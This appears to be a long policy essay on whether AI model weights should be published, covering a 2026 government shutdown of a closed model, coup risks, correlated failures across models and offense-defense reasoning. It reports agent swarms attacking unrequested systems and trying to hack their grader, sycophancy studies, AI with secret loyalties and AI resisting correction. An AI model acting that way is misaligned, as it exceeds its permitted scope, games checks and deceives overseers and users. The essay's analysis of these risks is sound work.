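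On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed an export licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned the next day with a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models. Customers got back a slightly different product, on terms that Anthropic and the government had settled. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised other companies to consider whether they needed to check their users' nationality.

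Nobody could have switched off the downloaded copies of K2.7 in this way. The Chinese company Zhipu launched GLM-5.2 on 13 June and cited the shutdown as evidence that American models were unreliable. Its shares rose 33%. The shutdown probably did only modest harm to most of Fable's customers, since they could use an older Claude or a competitor's model for eighteen days. It would be worse for a business that had built its product around something only Fable could do. People who get an open model through an American cloud company are exposed too, because the government can order that company to stop serving it. Only those who run the weights on their own machines, or can quickly move to a host abroad, are fully protected.

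The ability to switch off a closed model is also a safeguard, because its owner could withdraw it within hours if it turned out to be really dangerous. Anthropic itself says governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair legal process, which it thinks the June order lacked. The case therefore supports the concentration premise's warning about a few people having great power over everyone else's AI, but whether open weights are the right remedy depends on how dangerous the model is.

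### Depending on the companies that publish

Users of open weights also depend on their suppliers, but only for new models. If every developer stopped publishing weights, K3.1 Pro's lag would grow from 93 days to about 458 after a year. Only Moonshot and Zhipu appear in Lambert's timeline for 2026, although Meta and Amazon released large models later in the year. Meta has already changed course more than once. According to Epoch's data, Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only as services, although its Qwen models were among the most popular open ones.

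A blog post summarised in daily.dev's *Open weights are quietly closing up* compares open models to generic drugs, which keep down the prices of branded ones. By Mozilla's figures, the best open model on 1 September was three points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index and cost 60% as much. The post warns that if open releases stop, a few Western and Chinese laboratories could keep far more of the value AI creates. The models already published would still limit what those laboratories could charge for models that are no more capable. DeepSeek raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times on 16 August, but any company with enough chips may host a published DeepSeek model and charge less.

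Companies need a reason to keep giving models away, since no licence obliges a developer such as Moonshot to publish its next one. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) describes the familiar strategy of making one product cheap or free so that customers buy more of another, such as cloud computing. A company can do this for years, but only as long as the other product sells.

### Open models and the seizure of power

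Altman and Musk's worst fear was that somebody would use AI to take over. The most careful treatment of this fear is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Like Buterin, they worry that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. They describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power. The head of a state or company could replace staff with AI systems loyal to that leader. Somebody could build secret loyalties into systems that others trust with weapons or government work. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at strategy, persuasion or hacking.

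Open weights bear most directly on exclusive access. The argument for them is that a small group gains a decisive advantage from AI only if its opponents lack anything comparable. Those opponents may be legislators, judges, journalists, rival companies or other governments, and most of them will never train a leading model. A published model gives them one that the group can't take back in a crisis. The Fable shutdown illustrates why this matters, because the government needed only one letter to make a company disable its best model worldwide. A government planning to stay in power illegally could try the same against its critics.

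The standard reply is that compute determines who has power. Alexander makes a version of this argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He explains that he and others attacked OpenAI's original plan because they imagined AI as an algorithm that could leak and let anyone become a leading lab. Instead, people who have a model's weights can use it but can't improve on it. This makes open weights less frightening than he once thought, but also a weaker check on whoever owns the most chips.

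By Mozilla's measure, a lag of 4.4 months lets the leader handle tasks roughly 1.74 times as long. That disadvantage is uncomfortable but hardly decisive. But a company with 100,000 chips could run about 6,000 times as many copies of a similar model as a newspaper with the sixteen chips needed to run Kimi K3. That would be enough to monitor a whole population or attack thousands of networks at once. The lag could also become more serious if AI begins to speed up its own development. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubled every month, a 4.4-month lag would let the leader handle tasks about 21 times as long.

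Besides the newspaper, possible defenders include cloud companies, foreign governments and large firms. They own many chips, but without open weights most of them would have no strong model that they fully control. Publishing weights could therefore raise the number of organisations able to resist a rogue laboratory from a few to perhaps several dozen, though they would still have to notice the plot in time and be willing to act. This is a real check on a company but a much weaker one on a head of government, who already commands the army and may be able to commandeer the data centres. If about three quarters of the compute is in the United States, defenders elsewhere would have little to match an American president who seized it.

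Open weights could also help the plotters. A group of officers with no contacts at an AI company could download a model and use it to attack communications or power supplies, work that once needed many specialists. Davidson and his co-authors favour sharing the strongest capabilities among several parties that can watch each other, which doesn't require giving them to everybody. A legislature and a court could each have guaranteed access to the models that the executive uses. This is better targeted than publishing the weights, but it works only while the laboratory and the government honour the guarantee. Open weights offer some protection if either breaks it. Alexander, who is neutral on open weights and doubts they can last, grants that without them people have fewer and harder ways to enter an age of advanced AI as "free yeomen rather than corporate serfs".

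### DeepSeek R1 and the case for inevitability

DeepSeek's R1 is good evidence that when one laboratory builds something, others will too. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and hid most of the reasoning from users. DeepSeek published the weights of a model with similar ability on 20 January 2025, along with a paper explaining its method. Its researchers took their general model, V3, and rewarded it for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, which a computer can check. By Raschka's count R1 was 130 days behind when it was released, exactly the time since the release of o1-preview, so OpenAI's secrecy had kept it ahead for little more than four months.

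DeepSeek had also done this under American restrictions on chip exports. It trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of those rules. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value as investors questioned whether AI would need so many chips.

R1 is stronger evidence that somebody will build advanced AI than that it will spread by itself. R1 spread because DeepSeek chose to publish the weights, when it could have sold the model only as a service, as OpenAI did with o1. So few companies can train such models that a change of policy at three or four of them could make the spread much slower.

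### American policy on open weights

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models, arguing that start-ups, researchers and businesses with sensitive data needed them and that American open models could become a global standard. It let developers decide whether to release their models and proposed cheaper access to compute for small users. It also called for stricter enforcement of export controls on chips. The administration evidently thought that restricting weights would do little good but that restricting hardware might still work.

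A year later the leading open models were Chinese, and the administration considered banning them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP", and suggested sanctions over Moonshot's alleged distillation of Fable. The policy writer Dean Ball, who had worked on the Action Plan at the White House, argued against open weights, partly because he thought free models would destroy the investment needed to build the best ones. Truth on the Market replied that his argument was inconsistent. If customers value the best models enough to pay for them, free substitutes are little threat, and if they don't, the extra ability isn't worth the price to them. But free models could threaten investment even if customers are willing to pay for the best ones. Customers might pay for a new model and leave three months later when a free one matches it, before its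 maker has recovered the cost of training.

The US government debated the ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla. Amodei had called such a ban protectionist and ineffective. He preferred to limit chip exports, prevent distillation and require safety tests for all powerful models, open or closed. The administration was also finishing a voluntary process for companies to submit advanced models before release.

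Whether restriction works depends largely on what a government tries to restrict. A ban on using K3 in the United States could not delete existing copies, and criminals would ignore it. Banks, universities and cloud companies generally obey the law, so the ban would still have a large effect on them. It would therefore remove the model mainly from the people least likely to misuse it, which is an odd result for a safety measure. The Next Web noted that Anthropic had made much the same complaint about the Fable order six weeks earlier, saying that other models could do what the government feared.

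The order cut off Fable for everyone within a day, because one company held the weights and one government had authority over that company. Restricting chips is an intermediate case. Chinese companies still trained strong models, and smugglers get some hardware through (in July 2026 Taiwan detained an Nvidia employee over alleged illegal exports to China). But the controls may have delayed the Chinese models and made them more expensive. Nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited chips, so R1 does not prove that the controls failed.

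The claim that restriction cannot work is therefore true of models that are already public, but doubtful for unreleased ones. A country can delay the next release by controlling the laboratory's weights or the chips used for training. The United States can control weights only at its own companies. To stop Moonshot from publishing its next model, the United States would need either the Chinese government's cooperation or a chip shortage severe enough to prevent Moonshot from training it.

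## Whether openness helps keep AI under human control

The arguments about who should have advanced AI mostly assume that whoever has it can make it do what they want. Critics in 2015 considered this controllability premise the weakest of the five. If it is false, publishing AI doesn't give people the power OpenAI's founders wanted to share, and it creates more places where something can go wrong.

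### Alexander's two developers

Alexander complained that the founders talked about who would "use" a superhuman AI as if it were a microwave. He joked that if Dr. Evil ever managed to use one, people should weep with joy, because at least somebody would have it under control. He thought the contest that mattered was between two developers, Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral, and the argument against publication starts from that contest. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and tests his for as long as necessary, while Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first.

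1. Skipping the tests saves years, so Dr. Amoral wins if both start from the same knowledge.
2. Dr. Good can still win if the best researchers see the danger and join him, because his team may then be far enough ahead to have time for testing.
3. If Dr. Good publishes his work, Dr. Amoral can download it and run it on a supercomputer while Dr. Good is still testing.
4. The most careless developer therefore sets the pace for everybody.

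How much openness threatens human control depends on how suddenly AI improves and how hard it is to control. Alexander worried about a hard takeoff, in which an AI as clever as a cow on 1 January might be building a ring around the sun by 1 February. He argued that evolution took millions of years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. This suggests that small changes in a brain can make an enormous difference to what its owner can do. If AI is like that, giving everyone an AI will achieve little, because soon after the first useful one appears nobody will control any of them.

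He observed that when Google Maps directs drivers off a cliff, Google quietly fixes the error. An AI more powerful than its makers might try to prevent such a fix. Tests on a version about as intelligent as a cow might also reveal little about the superhuman version, which would have many more ways to cause trouble.

If progress is slow and control is easy, the world probably ends up with many roughly equal AIs, and then it matters who owns them. Alexander accepted that OpenAI's plan made most sense in that case, but he thought the benefit was small even then, since governments break up companies that grow too powerful. He argued that an AI's owner could defeat the US military only if the AI improved too quickly for the government to react, which is the hard takeoff scenario, where publishing is most dangerous. His reasoning works fairly well against the fear of a company like Google, but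 it overlooks the possibility that the government itself uses AI to seize power. In his nuclear comparison, the world survived America's brief monopoly on the bomb, but would probably not have survived if someone had tried to end that monopoly by sending every library the plans for an unstable super-bomb.

Alexander's scenario applies less well to open weights than to the published designs he had in mind. Dr. Amoral could use a published design to finish a dangerous AI before anyone has tested it, whereas open weights let him run a model that its maker has already finished and may have tested. The weights still give him a better starting point for his own work, but he needs a great deal of compute to build something more powerful from them.

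### Time to pause

In 2016 Bostrom explained in more detail why a careful developer needs a lead. Suppose that part of the control mechanism can only be designed once the rest of the AI is working, and that this takes six months. A developer who is a year ahead can pause to do this work, but one who is only a month ahead would lose the lead, possibly to someone less careful. A lead also matters for safety measures that reduce performance. If the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe version, only a developer with a comfortable lead can use it without being overtaken.

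Openness shrinks developers' leads over their rivals and adds competitors, and Bostrom expected a large enough group to include at least one team willing to go ahead without safeguards. If each of n developers independently has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95^n, or 14% for three developers and 92% for fifty. The cost of compute has so far kept the number of leading developers much closer to three than to fifty.

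*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as intended). He called the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. So a developer in a close race can pause, but this pause is about a quarter as long as the one in Bostrom's example.

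Open weights explain only part of the pressure. Anthropic's nearest competitors, OpenAI and Google, keep their best models closed, and the race between them would be close even if nobody published anything. Open Chinese models matter more if the American companies all slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports fears among American companies and policymakers that a slowdown by one side would give China the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the American lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions. That seems right for a delay of weeks but doubtful for one of six months or more.

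Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, reversed Bostrom's argument and proposed openness as a way to slow the race. The law would require companies to release the weights of any model they offer to the public. Gold expects other regulation to end up protecting the big companies, because only they know enough to help write it. An open-weights law might slow the race because, as Bostrom had described, developers may invest less in finding a new idea if they can't profit from being the only ones who have it.

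The law might well reduce investment, but Gold would exempt models that companies use only internally, so a laboratory could keep its best model off the market and use it to build the next one out of public view. Dr. Amoral would also get the weights of every model offered for sale.

### Many AIs with the same flaw

Altman expected that if one AI went wrong, the many others would restrain it. Bostrom doubted this, partly because AIs can restrain each other without doing humans any good. He pointed out that competition among modern humans did little for the other hominid species. He also warned that AIs copied from one template, or only slightly modified, might all have the same flaw in their controls. Openness could make this more likely by encouraging laboratories to use the same code instead of writing their own. But it also increases the number of developers, so he thought its overall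 effect on diversity was ambiguous.

The statistics behind this warning are simple. Developers first train a base model, which is slow and expensive, and then train it further to make an assistant. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) compares models that share a base with models that have separate ones. Let q be the probability that a model built on a particular base fails at some task. If k models have separate bases, the probability that they all fail is (the average of q)^k. If they share a base, it is the average of q^k, which is never smaller than the first probability and can be much larger.

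Suppose one base model in ten has a hidden flaw. Models built on a flawed base fail 90% of the time, and models built on any other base fail 1% of the time. A single model then fails about 10% of the time on average. Five models built on separate bases all fail in about one case in 100,000, while five built on the same base all fail in about 6% of cases. Repeating only the later training generally won't remove a flaw that comes from the base.

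Real models do seem to inherit some, but not all, of their bases' faults. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tested language models for cognitive biases, errors in judgment like those psychologists find in people. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same later training data. This was also true of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that outside developers had trained further. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that small models with the same base and the same safety training failed on almost the same test prompts. The correlation was 0.984, compared with 0.811 when the bases came from separate training runs on the same data.

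A study of sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user who has offered no new evidence, points the other way. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) gave models short moral stories, inserted a verdict as if the model had already given it, and then had a user disagree. They measured how much more often the model dropped the verdict after the disagreement than after a neutral remark. Models with the same base but different later training gave in on different stories. When the researchers predicted where Tülu 3, an 8-billion-weight model, would give in, using results from an earlier stage of its later training removed 85% of the remaining error. Using results from a model trained from the same base by another route removed only 19%.

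These results are consistent if models with the same base and later training fail alike, and changing the later training changes some of those failures. A thousand people who run Kimi K3 as Moonshot released it therefore have a thousand AIs with the same weaknesses. Heavily retrained copies will have partly different weaknesses, though not necessarily fewer.

Counting AIs can greatly exaggerate the protection they offer. A group of n forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market made up of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one copy alone.

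Using models from different companies to check one another may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when different companies built them. If that continues, better models will be worse at catching each other's errors. But some questions are hard for everyone, and *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that there is no neutral baseline for judging whether models agree too much.

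All these experiments concern wrong or unwise answers, which even an obedient AI can give. An incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, is closer to what Altman was talking about. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was minimal, and agents with different owners may behave differently from these, which were working on a common task. Still, the agents helped each other misbehave, the opposite of what the counterbalance premise predicts. The failure also happened at a company that keeps its best models closed, and Amodei reported milder incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic.

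### From mutual restraint to public scrutiny

Later advocates of openness usually rely on people, not on other AIs, to deal with an AI that goes wrong by itself. They expect outsiders to examine a published model, find its faults and help correct them. Mozilla's 2023 statement makes this argument, as Zuckerberg did later. The July 2026 letter on Microsoft's site makes a version of it too, saying open-source software has shown that transparency can be more secure than obscurity. The argument requires skilled people who have access to the model and some way to act on what they find, but it doesn't require the AIs to be equally strong, or even obedient.

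Bostrom had considered a similar argument in 2016. He noted that outsiders who can study an AI can make it more powerful as well as safer, so openness has no obvious advantage for safety. But developers may deceive themselves more easily about safety than about ability, because tests quickly show what a system can do. If so, outside critics are especially useful for safety.

In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) proposed a compromise in which a company would publish the part of the code that specifies an AI's goal and withhold the part that makes the AI good at reaching it. The public could then check the goal but could not run the whole system, which might be hard to shut down once it had spread. Her proposal suits an AI whose goal is written in a few lines of code, but a language model's training objective, such as predicting the next word, is already known and reveals little about how the finished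 model will behave.

The comparison with software also starts to fail here, because weights, unlike the code of Linux or of Volkswagen's emissions software, have no lines for an outsider to read. Outsiders have to rely mainly on tests, which are much better at revealing a fault than at showing that there is none. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note that no practical theory yet predicts which abilities a model will develop from its training data. Customers of a closed model can run many of the same tests.

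A programmer can often repair a program by correcting a few lines, but a model's developer normally has to train the model further, which may change its other behavior, and then test it again. The corrected version must also reach the people using the model.

Casper and colleagues give an example of the last difficulty. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI was able to restore an earlier version because the model ran on its own computers. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. The example also shows that outsiders can find a serious fault in a closed model without its weights.

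The difference from software is smaller for users who want the repair. Moonshot could publish a corrected K3, and a hospital could download it much as it installs a security update. Many computers run outdated software too. But a software patch usually protects the person who installs it, whereas some repairs to an AI protect other people from its owner. An owner who wants the harmful behavior will keep the old copy or remove the safeguard with further training. Microsoft and the other signatories admit that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Public scrutiny of a released model is therefore most useful to careful users and to developers of later models.

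### What researchers have learned from open weights

Open weights have helped safety research. In the 2025 talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper said this benefit was hard to overstate. DeepSeek's release of R1, for example, let independent researchers study a model close to the best of its day.

Huang and Cai could not have done their study with closed models. They examined 741 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in its training) from 30 lines of open models. In most of the lines, they found sycophancy before the last stages of training, which reward answers that people like and which researchers often blame for sycophancy. One model, OLMo 3, at first abandoned its verdicts 24 percentage points more often when a user disagreed. The difference grew to 59 points soon after the developers added examples of instructions to the initial training.

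The later stages of training mostly determined which questions a model gave in on. For the 70-billion-weight version of Tülu 3, 90% of the weak spots that the researchers predicted from its own previous stage were correct, compared with only 50% when they used a model that came from the same base by another route. An auditor therefore can't safely assume that a new assistant shares the weak spots of an older one from the same base.

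Other research tries to make open models safer before release. In a 2025 experiment, O'Brien, Casper and others removed text about a dangerous subject from a model's training data. According to Casper, the model was about ten times as resistant as models with earlier defences to attempts to train the knowledge back in. The filtering took less than 1% of the training compute. But the model could still answer questions on the subject if somebody gave it a textbook, and the filter also removed many harmless documents.

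Much of this work required more than the weights, and some of it didn't need a leading model. Huang and Cai used checkpoints that Moonshot and Meta don't normally publish, and O'Brien and his colleagues had to choose the training data themselves. Small, fully open models from universities and non-profits are often better for such research than a huge model with undisclosed data. This weakens the safety argument for releasing the weights of the most powerful models, though some faults may appear only in those models. Amodei compares aligning the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and calls today's models an almost endless source of insight.

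Laboratories can also allow scrutiny without publishing anything. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. They can examine unreleased models and the training process, which nobody can do with downloaded weights. But there are few of these evaluators, and for now they depend on the company's permission. A researcher who has downloaded K3 can study it without asking Moonshot and can publish results that embarrass the company.

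### Gradual progress and AI that builds AI

AI has improved quickly since 2015, but there has been nothing like the leap from cow to ring-builder in a month that Alexander described. Other companies have generally matched each advance within months. This gave people time to find faults in models too weak to do enormous harm, and to correct them in the next ones. It also helps explain why Alexander had become neutral on open weights by 2026.

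But only half of his condition for openness has been met, because control has not been easy. In 2015 he concentrated on two cases, slow progress with easy control and fast progress with hard control, but so far the world has had something like slow progress with hard control. Public scrutiny is very useful in that case, because there is time to use what researchers learn. The models they study stay in circulation with their faults, but those faults are likely to be survivable as long as each model is only a little more capable than the last.

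Progress may not stay gradual. Amodei thinks AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. Willison noted in *Open letters about AI development* (2026) that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was producing 80% of the company's code. Open models have started to do such work too. Kimi K3 designed a chip for running a small model based on its own architecture.

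In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls for a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on more capable ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this wait almost laughably short. Even if there were six more generations of Claude before AI reached a critical level of ability, a number he considers optimistic, the waits would add only twelve weeks.

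Open weights make any such limit harder to maintain. A law can require Anthropic and OpenAI to wait before they use a new model to build its successor. But once an open model is equally good at AI research, anyone with enough chips can use it to build a successor without waiting. At the average lag that Epoch AI measured in early 2026, this would happen about four months after the closed model came out. Compute is still the main barrier, and it is why so few people have been in a position to act as Dr. Amoral. AI researchers work on making AI cheaper to train, among other things, so AI that does their job well could lower that barrier.

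## The offense-defense objection and how critics revised it

When Levy asked about Dr. Evil, Altman's answer relied on the many good owners of AI to contain the few bad ones. Even if every AI obeys its owner, this defense works only against attacks that people can stop. A LessWrong reader pointed this out immediately, and in 2016 Bostrom turned it into an argument about how many people hold a dangerous technology.

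He imagined that biotechnology makes it cheap to engineer a microorganism that devastates the natural environment, while protection against it remains prohibitively expensive. If many independent groups have the technology, one of them will eventually release the organism, whether by accident, in a war, as part of a blackmail plot, or because somebody wants the world to end. A release becomes more likely as more groups acquire the technology, even if all the others have good intentions.

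Bostrom worried more generally that at some stage of progress, some technology might favour destruction too strongly. Biotechnology was one candidate, along with cyberwarfare, drones and molecular machines, but he did not claim that it would turn out this way. He therefore thought it might be better for the world to have an institution that could coordinate everybody, which would be easier to set up if only a few actors had advanced AI at first. He did not mean a dictatorship, since many people's wishes could guide such an institution. But his remedy still starts with only a few actors having advanced AI, which is the main danger according to the concentration premise.

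### What a million holders do to the odds

An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose each holder of a technology has a one-in-a-million chance of attacking with it in any given year. With n holders, the chance of at least one attempt that year is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n.

This comes to about 0.1% for 1,000 holders and 63% for a million. A million holders is realistic for a popular open-weight model such as gpt-oss-120b, even if many of its monthly downloads are repeats.

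Many attempts fail, so the defenders matter too. If p is each holder's yearly chance of attacking, s the share of attempts that get through and h the harm each success does, then

expected harm per year = n × p × s × h.

If defenders let through half of all attempts when there are 1,000 holders, one attack succeeds every 2,000 years on average. To keep that rate with a million holders, they can let through only one attempt in 2,000, a thousandth of the earlier share.

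Altman's premise requires s or h to fall at least as fast as n rises. That can happen when one defender's work protects everybody. For example, if a volunteer uses an open model to find a flaw in a widely used program and the program's maker fixes it, every user is safer. A fall that fast is much less likely when defenders protect only themselves, because attackers can move on to someone unprotected.

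The example has obvious weaknesses. Most people who download a model could not carry out a serious attack, so n should count only those who could. The first 1,000 holders may be vetted professionals with a much lower p than the public, which would make wide release look even worse. But some attackers already have tools that work just as well, so a release adds nothing to the danger from them. Bostrom left these questions open, and later critics had to work out when the objection applies.

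### What happens when both sides get stronger

The offense-defense balance is how much a technology helps attackers compared with defenders. Military scholars often express it as a ratio, such as three dollars of attack for every dollar of defense. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argued that the ratio can change as both sides spend more. For example, a wall along half a border achieves little because an army can go around it, but doubling its length to close the border makes it much more than twice as useful.

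They applied the same idea to software flaws that the defender doesn't know about. Suppose a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds D at random and repairs them. As long as neither finds more than N, the attacker can expect to have

A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws. With 100 flaws in the system, if each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 that still work. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the number is back down to 9, and if both find all 100, it is zero. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker first and the defender later.

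This is the best theoretical support the counterbalance premise has received. If AI makes everybody better at finding flaws, open weights would be most dangerous while models are moderately good at finding them, and could favour defenders once models find nearly all of them. Similar AIs are poor at catching each other's mistakes, but when everyone has the same model, attackers and defenders will also tend to find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe showed helps the defender.

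But the model leaves out new flaws, which programmers add all the time. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated discovery could favour either side in the short run, but would clearly favour defence in the long run if defenders' tools could find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

The defender also has to look for flaws and fix them. If the attacker finds 50 of the 100 flaws and the defender looks for none, the attacker can use all 50. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this point about organisations that lag behind in security, arguing that the favourable result depends on companies investing in security. A small water company can download an open model for free, but it still needs somebody to run the model and repair the flaws it finds.

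Garfinkel and Dafoe listed four conditions that together produce the pattern. First, a defender who fully covers a point must be able to stop nearly any attack there. Second, with enough investment, the defender must be able to cover every point. Third, at lower levels of investment, the attacker must be able to find a gap. Fourth, an attack must fail if it is stopped at every point, but do some damage if it gets through a single gap. They thought defence against drone swarms might meet these conditions but missile defence probably would not. They left attacks with pathogens for future work, although Bostrom's example had been a microorganism. If nobody has effective protection against a germ, the first condition fails, and more spending on both sides may never favour the defender.

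### Why software is a poor guide to other dangers

When OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, it called its policy "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security. In that field, people who discover a flaw usually tell the software's maker first and the public later. OpenAI's critics drew on the same field to argue for publishing everything. A University of Washington team released the code, and later the weights, of Grover, a model designed to write fake news. The team reasoned that attackers could easily build their own version and that defenders needed to study the threat.

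Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned against this comparison. Publication can help both attackers and defenders, so its effect on security depends on what each side would have known anyway and what each can do with the knowledge. Software is unusually favourable because defenders can often act quickly and completely on what they learn.

| What researchers publish | Possible defence | How the defence spreads |
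|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | A patch, often ready within weeks | Automatic updates |
| A way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Giving up the master-key system | Someone changes the locks in each building |
| How to make a new virus | A vaccine, if one is possible | Health services vaccinate the population |
| Software that imitates a person's voice | No longer trusting familiar voices on the phone | Huge numbers of people change a habit |

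For some knowledge, hardly any defensive use exists. A design for a centrifuge that enriches uranium does not help anyone build a better bunker.

Shevlane and Dafoe expected much AI misuse to resemble the voice example, because AI imitates what people do and can exploit the ways they deal with each other. Criminals had already faked a chief executive's voice over the phone. Software that detects fakes would help only if somebody ran it on people's calls, which would mean surveillance, expense and false alarms. Attackers can also test their fakes against a published detector and keep the ones it misses.

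They also argued that publication most benefits people with intermediate skill, because experts could often have made the discovery themselves and beginners may be unable to use it. Publishing weights extends that benefit to people who could use a model but could never afford to train one. Zuckerberg and Howard liked this about publishing weights, but it also helps attackers with some skill and little money.

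Researchers often defend a release by saying that somebody else would soon publish the same thing, an argument close to the inevitability premise. Shevlane and Dafoe rejected it as a reason for an individual decision. If ten laboratories each publish because the other nine probably will, all ten can be right about the others even though the field could have avoided publishing. Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to ask what policy they would like the whole field to follow. That is a good answer when laboratories can influence each other, but a weaker one when a competitor is certain to publish regardless.

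They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of cases. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out the other benefits of open science, so this was not a complete argument for secrecy. Their emphasis on social habits fits voice fraud better than hacking. When attackers use AI to break into computers, defenders can respond with patches if they install them in time.

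### Releases that nobody can undo

By 2023 the dispute was about powerful general models, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) applied this reasoning to their weights. It emphasised that publishing weights is irreversible and that there was no reliable way to stop people from removing a model's safeguards through further training. Tests of the version a developer releases are therefore a poor guide to what others can turn the model into.

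The low cost of running a model adds to the problem. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta's largest Llama 2 cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while an answer to a 750-word prompt cost between 0.2 and 6 cents. Zuckerberg expected defenders to win because they have far more compute. That advantage helps against someone who sends millions of scam messages, but much less against an attacker who needs to find only one critical weakness in a power company's systems, which may not take many answers.

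Seger and colleagues accepted that open source had so far brought substantial net benefits, and thought that current models had arguably not reached the level at which the most extreme risks begin. They concluded that developers should not open some models likely to appear soon, "at least initially". Those models might become safe to publish later, once society was better prepared. In the meantime, developers could release models in stages, give researchers and auditors special access, and let the public take part in decisions about AI. Seger and colleagues only tentatively held that openness would favour attackers, because the balance depends on the model, the field and what the developer releases.

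A developer can release a model's weights later but cannot take them back, which is a strong reason to wait when waiting will bring useful information. During the delay, however, schools and hospitals that would benefit go without the model, and another developer may publish a similar one. The weights may also leak while the developer waits. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model only with approved researchers, and a week later the weights leaked onto the internet.

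The proposed alternatives would preserve many of the scientific benefits, but they don't meet the decentralists' main demand, since people would still depend on the company's permission or on whoever oversees it.

### How much does one more release add?

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) shifted the argument from what an open model can do to how much risk it adds, or its marginal risk. Zuckerberg also argued in terms of marginal risk a few months later, but the paper compared open models with closed ones as well as with web search. It listed six points that anyone warning about a kind of misuse should address.

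1. Who would attack, how, and with what resources?
2. How large is the danger without open models?
3. What defences already exist?
4. What evidence is there that open models increase the danger?
5. How easily can defenders respond to the increase?
6. What does the analysis assume, and how uncertain is it?

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" examined seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found that six left out or only partly covered some points in its framework for assessing risk. These gaps did not make the studies wrong, but none of the six was enough on its own to show that open models made society less safe. The gaps also explained why people argued past each other, because some had asked whether a model could help an attacker and others whether existing defences would stop the attack.

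The critics reached different conclusions about their own two examples. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, since attackers and defenders had used such tools for years. They also doubted that a closed model's owner could reliably spot misuse, because an attacker's request to find a flaw looks much the same as a security engineer's. For fake sexual images of real people, they judged the marginal risk to be considerable already. Open image models could run on a phone, produce pictures of a particular person and work without the filters that closed services impose, and victims had already suffered. The main defense was to stop people from sharing the images or the models made to produce them.

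Kapoor and colleagues based their favourable verdict on software flaws on the stated assumptions that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers, that they would invest in using them, and that the balance would not shift dramatically as models improved. If an open model matches the best tools that a hospital's security staff can get, the first assumption no longer holds. The verdict could therefore be right in 2024 and wrong two years later, even if the method was sound.

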